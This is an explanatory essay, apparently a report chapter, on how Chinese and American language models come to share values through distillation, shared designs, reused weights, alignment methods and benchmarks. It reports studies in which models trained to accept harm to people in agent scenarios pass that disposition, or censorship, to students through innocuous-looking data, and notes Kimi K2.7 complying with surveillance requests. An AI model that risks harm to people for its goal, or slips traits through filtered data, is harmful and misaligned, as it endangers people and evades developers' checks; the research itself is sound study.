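This is a reason to expect little transfer from Claude to Qwen through code. Nobody outside Anthropic has Claude's weights, so a Chinese company that trains on Claude's code starts from a different model. But if Alibaba trains a new Qwen model on the outputs of another built on the same base model, even lists of numbers can transfer preferences. Agreement between two Qwen models is therefore weaker evidence of convergence than agreement between Qwen and Claude.

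### Transfer between model families

Later work shows that transfer can occur without a shared starting model, though transfer through numbers is then much weaker. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Llama model on the same million lists of numbers from a Qwen model that favoured cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

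*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) separates the things a teacher and student can have in common. The researchers trained small models under many settings, including models from Pythia, a family built for research. They counted a student as a success if it preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Successful students | Median rise in preference among them |
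|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Tang and colleagues got more consistent transfer with a method in which the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next word. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. A Chinese developer could use this method with an open-weight American model, though not with Claude.

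Skills may transfer between model families even less easily than preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student got better at counting letters after training on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A Nemotron student reached 9.5% accuracy, against 9.3% for a control, although direct training on counting raised the same model's accuracy to 80.9%.

Ordinary prose transfers attitudes between model families better than numbers do. The Alignment Forum post *subliminal learning across models* reports that favourable attitudes to Catholicism, the United Kingdom, Stalin and Ronald Reagan passed from one family to another through normal-looking text. Part of this transfer may come from related wording that the filters missed. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 examples in a similar Catholicism dataset. When they regenerated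 the data and filtered it with a different AI judge, students trained under the tightest restriction named Catholicism about half as often.

### Moral and political values before and after distillation

Two recent experiments come closer to testing moral judgement than those on animals and famous names. In one, Liu and colleagues used as teachers some of the Llama models they had trained on mixtures of American survey opinions. They paired teachers that leaned towards opposite groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and had each teacher answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets covering common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They trained students on these answers and then asked the students the opinion questions.

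The paired teachers differed by an average of 62.8 percentage points in their agreement with one of the two groups. Their students differed by 5.6 points for OLMo, 3.6 for a smaller Llama and 1.5 for Qwen. The Qwen students thus took over about 2% of the disagreement between their American teachers.

Even these small gaps may not be entirely differences of opinion. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the apparent leaning of models trained on the opinion data usually reversed too. The models had partly learned to pick high or low option numbers, and a student model could inherit that tendency without inheriting a political view.

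In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) found a much larger effect. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid it. They tested both with scenarios where an AI agent must choose between advancing its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. The first copy avoided harm in 24.9% of cases and the second in 56.3%. Both copies then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only those that both could answer correctly.

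Students trained on these answers differed in the same direction as their teachers. Among students based on Granite, a model from the American company IBM, those taught by the harm-avoiding copy avoided harm in 51.5% of cases, compared with 28.1% for those taught by the other copy. That gap is about three-quarters as large as the one between the teachers. The result is direct evidence that an American model can pick up a moral disposition from a Chinese one through correct answers about science, and there is no obvious reason why the reverse could not happen.

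Tang and Yen traced part of the effect to about 2% of the positions in the text, where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. The words were ordinary ones such as "how" and "rather". Ignoring those positions in training cut Granite's gap from 23.5 points to 9.5. Having another model paraphrase the answers did not remove the effect, unlike the caveman rewriting in the identity experiment. Further training on human safety preferences made the students more cautious, but those taught by the harm-accepting teacher stayed less cautious than those taught by an unmodified Qwen.

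The effect was not universal. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers from the French company Mistral, Granite's students hardly differed. The students also did not consistently follow their teachers in how readily they refused harmful requests.

The two experiments differ too much for a simple explanation of the contrast. Tang and Yen's students learned from long written explanations by a larger teacher, while two of Liu and colleagues' three datasets taught only a number or letter. A general willingness to risk harm may also pass on more easily than a position on a particular political issue. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) supports this last idea, finding that students trained only on a teacher's text could take over broad properties but inherited little of a refusal that appeared only after a specific trigger.

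The smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 and released did not take over its most conspicuous political behaviour. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 questions, mostly about Chinese politics, that R1 refused or answered with a stock reply favourable to China. DeepSeek had trained six Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples from R1, and these refused or gave stock replies to between 0.15% and 0.30% of the same questions. This count would probably have missed pro-government views that a model expressed in its own words.

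A few dozen examples can be enough to pass R1's censorship on to another model. When the researchers added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a Qwen model on them, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Training on DeepSeek's 800,000 samples had not had this effect.

Distillation therefore explains some of the agreement in the moral surveys better than the rest. Both blocs' models rate care highly, and Tang and Yen found that concern about harm can pass between model families even through science answers. Tolerance of homosexuality and casual sex is a more specific position, so if Chinese models learned it from American ones, they probably did so from text about those subjects.

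## Transformer designs, reused weights and moving researchers

Chinese and American developers also share model designs, trained weights and researchers. A design specifies how a model computes its answers, and anyone can copy it from a published report without taking the original model's training text. Weights are the numbers that training produces, so a company that builds on another's weights starts with what the earlier model learned, including its values. Researchers who change employers take their methods with them, and perhaps their ideas about how an assistant should behave.

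### DeepSeek-V4 and Inkling, part by part

Two open-weight models from 2026 show how much of a design Chinese and American developers can share. DeepSeek released a preview of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April, and the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling in July. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Thinking Machines reports that Inkling has 975 billion and uses 41 billion. Both models can handle a million tokens of text at once, and both are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes how similar the structure of recent models still is to that of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

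Attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Checking all of a million earlier tokens for each prediction would be very slow, so DeepSeek-V4 and Inkling reduce the work in different ways. DeepSeek-V4 merges groups of earlier tokens into single entries and keeps only the recent ones separate. Most of Inkling's layers use only the last 512 tokens, while one layer in six uses the whole text.

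Position encoding lets a model account for how far apart two tokens are. DeepSeek uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates the numbers representing a token by an amount that depends on its position. Inkling instead learns an adjustment based on distance, which Thinking Machines found to work better, especially on longer texts. Both models use RMSNorm for normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through a model to keep them in a workable range.

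In a mixture of experts, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. This lets a very large model run with the computation of a much smaller one. DeepSeek's version also has shared experts that process every token. Thinking Machines says that Inkling's mixture of experts "largely follows DeepSeek-V3", with a router that picks six of 256 experts for each token, plus two shared experts.

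The optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Both companies used Muon for most parameters. Training proposes a change to each matrix of parameters, which one can write as UΣVᵀ, where U and V record the directions of the change and Σ records how strong each direction is. Muon replaces this with approximately

UΣVᵀ → UVᵀ

which makes all the directions equally strong. If the training text pushed a matrix ten times harder in one direction than in another, Muon would move it equally far in both. The calculation is the same whether the text is a sermon or a computer program.

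The table sets out the comparison, with the layer counts for Inkling from Raschka.

| Part | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Inkling | Where the idea appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Compressed entries plus a window of recent tokens | 55 layers with a 512-token window, 11 with full view | Google, 2017; compression in DeepSeek's own reports |
| Position encoding | RoPE | Learned adjustment for distance | RoPE: Zhuiyi, a Shenzhen company, 2021; relative positions: Google, 2018 |
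| Normalisation | RMSNorm | RMSNorm | Zhang and Sennrich, 2019 |
| Mixture of experts | DeepSeek's design | Largely DeepSeek's design | Google's GShard, 2020; DeepSeek's version, 2024 |
| Optimiser | Muon, with AdamW for some parts | Muon, with Adam for the rest | Blog post by Keller Jordan and others, 2024 |

Both blocs contributed to these ideas. The American model uses a Chinese mixture-of-experts design but not RoPE, which Chinese researchers invented and Meta had made standard through Llama. According to *LLM internals*, most open models since 2023 follow Llama's design directly or with slight changes.

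Muon's history shows how quickly such an idea can spread. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) cites the 2024 blog post as Muon's origin. Moonshot's researchers then adapted Muon to large language models and, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), used it to train the model of that name. DeepSeek adopted several of Moonshot's adjustments for V4, but left out a fix for unstable attention because its own normalisation made the fix unnecessary. In America, Thinking Machines used Muon for Inkling, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes another open-weight model trained with it.

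DeepSeek also credits OpenAI, among others, with a trick called the attention sink. Normally the shares of attention that a model gives to earlier tokens must add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even when nothing is relevant. The sink adds a learned number z′ to the calculation:

share of token j = exp(zⱼ) / ( Σₖ exp(zₖ) + exp(z′) )

where zⱼ is the token's relevance score. If there are two earlier tokens with exp(z) = 1 each, they get half of the attention each without the sink. If exp(z′) is 8, they get a tenth each, and the model ignores most of what came before.

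Some designs from both countries depart further from the standard. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers, 69 of which use a form of attention that keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra combines transformer layers with Mamba, another design that keeps a running summary.

### Models built on another company's weights

Two Chinese projects from 2023 show the difference between sharing a design and sharing weights. The company 01.AI used Llama's design for its Yi models but trained them from scratch, so they inherited nothing from Llama's weights. Chinese-LLaMA, an open project, started from Llama's trained weights and continued the training on Chinese text, so it could have kept views that Llama learned from mostly English text. DeepSeek made two of its smaller R1 models by training Llama models on R1's answers, so they could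 have inherited values from both Llama and R1.

More recently, American companies have built on Chinese weights. Hsiao (2026) writes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that the borrowing "goes both ways". The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the American coding company Cursor, says that Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 as its base model after testing candidates on coding knowledge and other criteria. Cursor continued pretraining the model on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 also starts from Kimi K2.5's weights.

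eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed the connection after users spotted references to Kimi. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base model. This doesn't mean that only a quarter of its values came from there, because Cursor spent its own share mostly on code.

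Under the post-training formula given earlier, rewards shift the balance between two answers only if the answers receive different scores. Suppose Kimi K2.5 answers nine times in ten that divorce is acceptable, and Cursor's rewards always score that answer and its opposite equally. Composer 2 would then also answer that divorce is acceptable nine times in ten. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, because learning to code can also change a model's other behaviour. We can therefore only infer that Composer 2 kept most of Kimi's moral views.

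Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5's weights. If a survey counted Composer 2 as American and Kimi K2.5 as Chinese, and found that they agreed closely about divorce, it would largely have questioned the same model twice. Composer 2's answers should count as separate evidence only to the extent that Cursor's training changed them for reasons unrelated to Kimi.

The problem is larger for studies that use many open-weight models. Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* reports that Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% by February 2026. A random sample of ten new models from that February would have included about seven descended from Qwen, wherever their developers were based. Researchers who want independent models therefore need to know which models each one was built from, and developers don't always make this clear.

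Weight reuse probably doesn't explain the agreement in the 2025 moral surveys. The best-known Chinese models in those surveys, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were pretrained by their own developers. Thinking Machines also trained Inkling from scratch, but at the start of post-training Inkling learned from Kimi K2.5's outputs. This is distillation from a Chinese model to an American one, the reverse of what American companies complain about.

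Further training can also remove some of the behavior a model inherits from the model it was built on. The American company Cognition built its coding model SWE-1.7 on Kimi K2.7 and reports that K2.7 completed 87% of tasks that other models refuse over human-rights concerns. Cognition then trained SWE-1.7 to match American models on such requests. Cognition reports that in one surveillance scenario, K2.7 carried out the request in all eight trials and SWE-1.7 refused in all eight. Cognition was testing its own product, and eight trials are few, but such a complete reversal is unlikely to be chance.

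SWE-1.7's agreement with American models about surveillance is no evidence of independent convergence, because Cognition trained it to agree. If it agrees about divorce with Kimi, the model it started from, it may just have inherited that position. A model built from another can therefore get some positions from its developer and others from the original model.

Some inherited behaviour may also be hard to detect. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. An American company could build on such a model, test it only in English and miss the inherited censorship. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes work by the San Francisco laboratory CTGT on removing such censorship, but a developer has to know the censorship is there before trying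 to remove it.

### Whether a design can favour certain values

A model's design makes some patterns easier to learn than others, possibly including moral ones. Suppose a transformer can represent one general rule, such as avoiding harm to anyone, more easily than a long list of duties that depend on kinship. Two transformers trained on entirely different texts might then both lean towards the general rule. This could help explain why the models in Haslett and colleagues' survey rated care highly but matched neither country's people on loyalty and authority. The optimiser might matter too, because Muon strengthens weak directions and so might help a model learn views that only a few texts express.

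These effects are conjectural. The moral surveys were not meant to compare transformers with other designs, so they can't show whether the design made any difference.

Thinking Machines' safety results allow a rough comparison on FORTRESS, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests about weapons and violence. Inkling scored 78.0%, and Nemotron 3 Ultra, with its Mamba layers, scored 77.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 36.0%, although its design is closer to Inkling's than Nemotron's is. Developers' choices about safety training probably explain the gap better than architecture does.

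But Nemotron keeps some transformer layers. Refusing requests about weapons is also a small part of a model's values, and developers train for it deliberately. A model's design might still affect its answers on subjects that developers pay less attention to.

One can reply that developers can train the same design to hold opposed values. Tang and Yen trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept harm and another to avoid it, and Bhatia and colleagues trained Llama models towards opposite positions on immigration. In a commercial example, Cognition started from Kimi's weights to build SWE-1.7 and reversed the behaviour of Kimi K2.7.

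This reply convincingly counters the claim that a design fixes a model's values, but it doesn't exclude a weaker tendency that training can override. Few developers train their models specifically on questions about casual sex, so a slight tendency might survive there even if training could easily remove it. To measure it, researchers could pretrain a transformer and a Mamba model on the same text, give both the same post-training and compare their moral answers. They would also need to compare two transformers that differed only in their random starting weights, to see how much disagreement arises by chance.

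If such an experiment found that transformers favour certain values, Chinese and American models could agree without sharing texts or preference data. This would support independent convergence less than its advocates might hope, because both blocs' models would have got their values partly from a design that Google published. Their agreement would be evidence about transformers, not about capable minds in general. So far, there is little evidence that the design affects values much, though it may have more effect on which mistakes models make.

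### Careers and working culture

The Hoover Institution (2026), a research centre at Stanford University, studied the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers, including the one on V4. It established affiliations for 271 of them. Of these, 145 (53.5%) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions, and another 80 (about 30%) had at some point been affiliated with an American one.

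Those 80 were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them now work in China. Foreign experience is also more common among the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten of whom had purely Chinese careers. A headcount of researchers with foreign experience may therefore understate how much DeepSeek learned from research abroad.

Many of the stays in America were short, however. The first version of *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examined the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. The Hoover Institution reports that 49 of the 201 researchers with traceable careers had held an American research position. Of those with American ties, 63% had spent just one year in the country.

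A researcher can learn a method in a year, but career records can't show whether that year also changed their view of how an assistant should talk about divorce, or whether that view influenced a model. Any effect of these careers on models' values is only inferred.

Some senior researchers have moved directly from leading American companies to Chinese ones. Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance in early 2025 to lead its basic AI research. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist later that year. People in such positions influence what a company trains its models to do, so they could more plausibly carry values between companies than a student who spent a year abroad. But they work with large teams, under Chinese rules and for employers with their own commercial aims.

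In early 2025, news organisations reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' travel. Such limits would slow the movement of people more than the spread of methods, because DeepSeek and Thinking Machines can learn from each other's published reports. Sequoia Capital cites a Reuters report that Chinese officials have also discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, which might affect the sharing of weights, though they have announced no final policy.

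Lambert visited many of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026 and described their working culture in Interconnects. He found they use much the same ingredients as American laboratories but organise the work differently. Many of the core staff are students, and he thinks they are more willing than American researchers to do unglamorous work that improves the final model. All the developers he describes mentioned building software with Claude.

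Far fewer of the researchers Lambert met had developed opinions about the social risks of AI than he was used to in America. When he raised moral debates about how models should behave, some seemed to find the subject out of place. He attributes this partly to their growing up in a system that discourages debate about how society should be organised. A reader who works at one of the laboratories replied that a pure engineering mindset, together with power, often crowds out moral and political thinking there. The reader also thought Lambert had underestimated the rivalry between Chinese laboratories.

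If Lambert is right, few Chinese researchers are likely to be deliberately giving their models American values. But this could make Chinese and American models more similar, because developers who don't choose a model's position on a subject such as divorce leave it to the training text, the preference data and any teacher model, and these inputs may be shared or American. This inference is based on conversations and applies least to the political subjects that Chinese rules cover.

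Lambert also describes Chinese companies as well suited to following quickly once others have shown that an idea works. He asks whether their models will always resemble the leading American ones of three to nine months earlier. A company trying to match an existing assistant has a reason to match its manner as well as its abilities, even if it never copies the assistant's answers. Some agreement in values could therefore come from Chinese developers using American products as their standard for a good assistant.

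## Published alignment methods and common benchmarks

American companies have published how they train assistants and what they tell the people who rate answers, so a Chinese company can try to match ChatGPT or Claude without copying their answers. Developers in both countries also compare their models on many of the same tests. If they follow similar instructions and aim for the same scores, their models could end up with similar values even if the developers share no data.

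### Algorithms that fit any preference

OpenAI and Anthropic built their early assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the sequence of fine-tuning, reward modeling and reinforcement learning described earlier. For the last step, most developers used PPO, an algorithm that needs another large model to predict an answer's expected score.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a method of the same name (DPO) that does without the separate reward model. Under the post-training formula given earlier, the finished model depends on the starting model and the rewards, so one can also work backwards from the two models to the rewards:

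r(x, y) = (1/β) · log( finished(y | x) / base(y | x) ) + c(x)

The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers. If people preferred answer A to answer B, DPO can therefore train the assistant directly by reducing

L = −log σ( (1/β) · [ log( π(A) / base(A) ) − log( π(B) / base(B) ) ] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer.

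Suppose the starting model, asked whether an unhappy couple should divorce, says yes 20% of the time, no 40% of the time and otherwise that it depends. An annotator prefers yes to no. With β set to 1, the loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.22 if training doubles yes to 40% and halves no to 20%. If the annotator had preferred no, doubling no to 80% and halving yes to 10% would have reduced the loss by the same amount, because the formula does not take into account what the answers say.

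DeepSeek's researchers introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It drops the extra model that PPO needs. The assistant instead writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with those of the others:

relative score of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

In the earlier example about a colleague who pads his expenses, the first grader gave 6.7 to reporting him, 8.3 to talking to him first and 5.7 to keeping quiet. The mean is 6.9 and the standard deviation is 1.1, so the relative scores are −0.2, +1.3 and −1.1, and the assistant learns to talk to him first. The other grader's scores, in the same order, were 6.7, 7.3 and 8.2, which become −1.2, −0.1 and +1.3. With these scores, GRPO trains the assistant to keep quiet about as strongly as the first grader's scores train it to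 talk to him first.

DeepSeek first used GRPO on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 answers to each, and raised its model's score on a competition-level test from 46.8% to 51.7%. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method saves memory, which helps explain why American developers adopted it. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes its use in SWE-RL, a Meta project that trained a model to fix software, and *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) uses it on a small OLMo model from the Allen Institute for AI. Alibaba used DPO, a method from Stanford, for Qwen2.5.

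Models trained with the same algorithm don't necessarily share values, because the algorithm doesn't supply the preferences they learn. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training copies of one Qwen model with GRPO and varying only the source of the grading criteria: an existing benchmark, GPT-5, Gemini or the paper's own automatic procedure. A Chinese model trained with a Chinese algorithm can therefore learn from American criteria, and an American model trained with an American algorithm can just as easily learn from Chinese criteria.

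The choice of algorithm affects how strongly a model adopts a preference. In the experiment where Bhatia and colleagues marked answers in favour of immigration as better, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53. SimPO, a variant that stops strengthening the preference once the preferred answer leads by a set margin, raised it by only 0.15. DPO also strengthened the model's existing leanings more easily than it reversed them.

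GRPO enlarges small differences between scores because it divides by their standard deviation. If a grader is almost indifferent and gives three answers 7.0, 7.1 and 7.0, the second answer gets a relative score of +1.4, slightly higher than the strongest preference in the expenses example. A slight preference shared by Chinese and American graders could therefore become a strong tendency in both countries' models, though the algorithm would only have magnified an agreement that the graders already had.

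### "Helpful, honest and harmless"

Some published methods come with a stated goal. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in 2021 that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and Haslett and colleagues call this a standard principle of the field. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI asked its labellers for answers that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and told them to put truth and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks.

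Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced much of the human labelling of harm with written principles. The model answers a request, criticises its answer against one principle and rewrites it, and developers train it on the rewritten answers. A model then chooses between pairs of answers using similar principles, and its choices are used to train a reward model. The principles include preferring responses that are "wise, peaceful, and ethical", considering what Mahatma Gandhi might say, and avoiding answers that are racist, sexist or too preachy.

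Developers can keep this procedure and change the principles. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) gives the example of Apertus, a Swiss model aligned with principles from Swiss constitutional values. A Chinese company could likewise write a constitution about harmony and duty to parents.

The Chinese documents mostly keep the American goals. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness among its labelling criteria. *MiniMax-01* (2025) adds correctness and says that its harmlessness criteria build on Constitutional AI. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also cites Constitutional AI, and DeepSeek used V3's own votes on answers as feedback. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese-language reward models, and *RMB* (2024), a Chinese benchmark for reward models, use the same vocabulary.

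| Document | Goals | Wording on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Truthfulness, helpfulness, harmlessness | No content leading to "illegal, immoral, or harmful behavior" |
| MiniMax-01 | Correctness, truthfulness, helpfulness, harmlessness | "safety protocols, content appropriateness, and legal compliance" |
| Cheems | Harmlessness, truthfulness, helpfulness | No harm to "individuals, devices, property, environment, or essential institutions" |
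| RMB | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Harm varies "across people, cultures, and contexts" |

Some of this wording is borrowed. RMB's criteria for harmlessness follow Askell and colleagues' 2021 paper almost word for word, including the example of a request to build a bomb and the remark about cultures. The list in *Cheems* matches the one OpenAI gave its labellers, which also covered people, equipment, property, the environment and institutions. The clearest difference is MiniMax's legal compliance, since Chinese law restricts political content that American law protects.

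Annotators can interpret the same words differently. Chinese survey respondents find casual sex harder to justify than Americans do, so a Chinese annotator applying Alibaba's word "immoral" might mark down an answer that approves of it. Even so, the Qwen models in Haslett and colleagues' survey leaned towards American answers. Alibaba's criterion is therefore probably not the source of their tolerance of casual sex, though it may not have hindered it either.

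In recent Chinese training, the model itself often applies the criteria. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek no longer uses conventional reward models for tasks without checkable answers. Instead, the model grades its own attempts against rubrics, with only a small set of human annotations. MiniMax used an early version of its own model for safety grading. If such a model has learned an American idea of harm from its pretraining text, it will interpret "harmless" that way when it grades, and training on its grades will reinforce the idea.

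Developers can also apply published constitutions and specifications in different ways. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) breaks Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude into separately scored behaviours, such as feedback that is too harsh, feedback that is too soft and advocacy of particular political views. AI feedback sets each behaviour's initial weight, which developers can then change. Two companies could start from the same constitution, weight the behaviours differently and train assistants that disagree.

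### Harmlessness as an explanation of the Care scores

Haslett and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training helped raise both blocs' care scores. The Chinese documents give this some support, since they show that companies in both countries trained for harmlessness. The suggestion is also consistent with care contributing about equally to both blocs' lean towards American answers, as one would expect if both had the same goal.

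English text in the pretraining data of both Chinese and American models would also produce that result. American respondents rate care highest, and a model could learn this from what Americans write, even without harmlessness training.

A model can refuse to explain how to make a bomb without giving much weight to compassion for people who suffer, so avoiding harm isn't quite the same as caring. In Tang and Yen's experiment, student models picked up their teacher's readiness to risk harm to people, but didn't consistently pick up its refusals. Training a model to refuse might therefore not change its answers to questions about care. Bhatia and colleagues trained models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness, and found little change in the models' stances on abortion, but they didn't ask about care.

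Even if the explanation is right, it covers only part of the agreement, since the care items accounted for only about a third of the lean on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Haslett and colleagues doubt that harmlessness explains the World Values Survey results. They add that where it does, harmlessness depends on a particular view of what counts as harm. For example, a parent who believes that smacking teaches discipline would not agree that an assistant avoids harm by condemning smacking.

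Harmlessness training thus plausibly explains part of the high care scores, but it does not explain tolerance for casual sex well. Researchers could fairly cheaply settle whether it raises care scores by training two copies of one base model on the same helpfulness data, adding harmlessness data for only one, and giving both the questionnaire.

Any company selling an assistant to the public would probably want it to be harmless, so Chinese and American developers could have arrived at that broad goal independently. Alibaba would have been very unlikely to release a model that helped people poison others, whatever Anthropic had published. The borrowed wording matters more for the details, such as whether an assistant should respect cultural differences about harm or how it should refuse a request.

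### How a test shapes a model that never trains on it

Benchmarks are standard tests that developers use to compare models. A benchmark affects a model even when its questions are kept out of the training data, because developers try several data mixtures, reward models and versions of the finished assistant, and tend to keep whatever scores best. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, introduces a suite of tests that the Allen Institute built to guide its development of base models.

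Selection by score also changes any trait that goes along with the score. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of an assistant and releases the one that does best on a test. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winner will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. For a trait such as readiness to refuse, the expected change is

shift in the trait = 1.54 × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the trait and the test score across the ten versions, and the shift is in standard deviations of the trait. With a correlation of 0.5, the released version will be about 0.77 standard deviations readier to refuse than the average one. If the correlation is zero, the trait stays where it was on average. A single choice among similar versions does little, but developers make many such choices in the course of a year.

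If Chinese and American developers select models using the same benchmark, they push them in the same direction on every trait that correlates with a high score, even if neither developer is aware of the trait.

A benchmark score can also be a poor guide to what developers want. Besides preference datasets, Ivison and colleagues compared two reward models of the same size, trained on different amounts of preference data. One scored 79.8 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and the other scored 61.0. But the assistant trained with the higher-scoring reward model averaged 61.6 over 11 tests, slightly below the other assistant's 62.2. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says DeepSeek plans broader evaluation to avoid "optimizing a fixed set of benchmarks", which can give a misleading impression of a model's abilities.

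### Tests that both blocs' models took in 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* reports 22 sets of results comparing DeepSeek's model with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other Chinese models. In November, *K2-Horizon* (2026) compared a new open model with the Chinese models MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.2 and five American models, including Inkling and Claude Sonnet 5. The table groups some of the tests by scoring method and adds the FORTRESS safety test from Thinking Machines' results for Inkling.

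| What earns a high score | Tests | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA-Verified, HMMT | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Working code or a completed task | SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0, LiveCodeBench, Toolathlon | *DeepSeek-V4* (and *K2-Horizon* for a version of Toolathlon) |
| Information found on the web | BrowseComp | *DeepSeek-V4*, *K2-Horizon* |
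| Work that a judge prefers to other models' work | GDPval-AA | *DeepSeek-V4*, *K2-Horizon* |
| Refusing harmful requests | FORTRESS | Thinking Machines |

These lists show which public tests developers use to compare models across the two countries. OpenAI and Anthropic may select their models mainly by private tests.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports 22 benchmark entries, none of which tests safety or values. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software, the four models with a reported score are almost level, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 80.6%, and Kimi K2.6 at 80.2%. On FORTRESS, a safety benchmark that DeepSeek doesn't report, Thinking Machines found a gap of 42 points between Inkling and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Chinese and American models have therefore become very similar on a coding benchmark that developers in both blocs pursue, while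 remaining far apart on this safety benchmark. Safety benchmarks are an unlikely explanation for any similarity in the two blocs' values, since the models score so differently on them.

MMLU, the general-knowledge test that Mazeika and colleagues used to measure capability, also tests moral judgement. Several hundred of its questions require the model to identify behaviour that is clearly wrong by ordinary American moral standards. Chinese and American developers have reported MMLU scores for years, so both had a small incentive to make their models good at American moral judgement. The effect on the models' values is probably slight, because most of these questions concern obvious wrongs rather than disputed subjects such as euthanasia, and a model can know what Americans think without agreeing.

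GDPval-AA depends more openly on judges' preferences. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs it and reports Elo ratings, which convert head-to-head results into points, as in chess. *DeepSeek-V4* lists 1674 for GPT-5.4 and 1554 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which means a judge would prefer GPT-5.4's work about two times in three. The tasks are professional, so the preferences are much more about the quality of reports and spreadsheets than about moral questions.

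### Public votes and AI judges

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, volunteers ask any question they like, compare answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The site names the models after the vote. Its leaderboard ranks Chinese and American models by these votes, which reflect the volunteers' immediate preferences.

Ivison and colleagues started from one finished assistant, a 13-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2, and used DPO to train a separate copy on each of 14 preference datasets, including two collections of Arena votes. Their safety score combines a test for toxic writing with a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests but answers harmless ones that only look dangerous.

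| Preference data | Safety | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None (the assistant before this step) | 91.8 | 44.2 |
| Arena votes, 2023 | 67.3 | 50.8 |
| Arena votes, 2024 | 58.1 | 50.7 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 93.1 | 45.4 |
| PRM800k (mathematics) | 91.9 | 43.4 |

Training on Arena votes made the assistant better at following instructions but much less safe. Ivison and colleagues think the volunteer voters generally prefer more toxic answers. Voters may also dislike refusals, including sensible ones. With PPO instead of DPO, training on the 2023 votes lowered the safety score only to 79.4, so how much safety falls depends partly on the algorithm.

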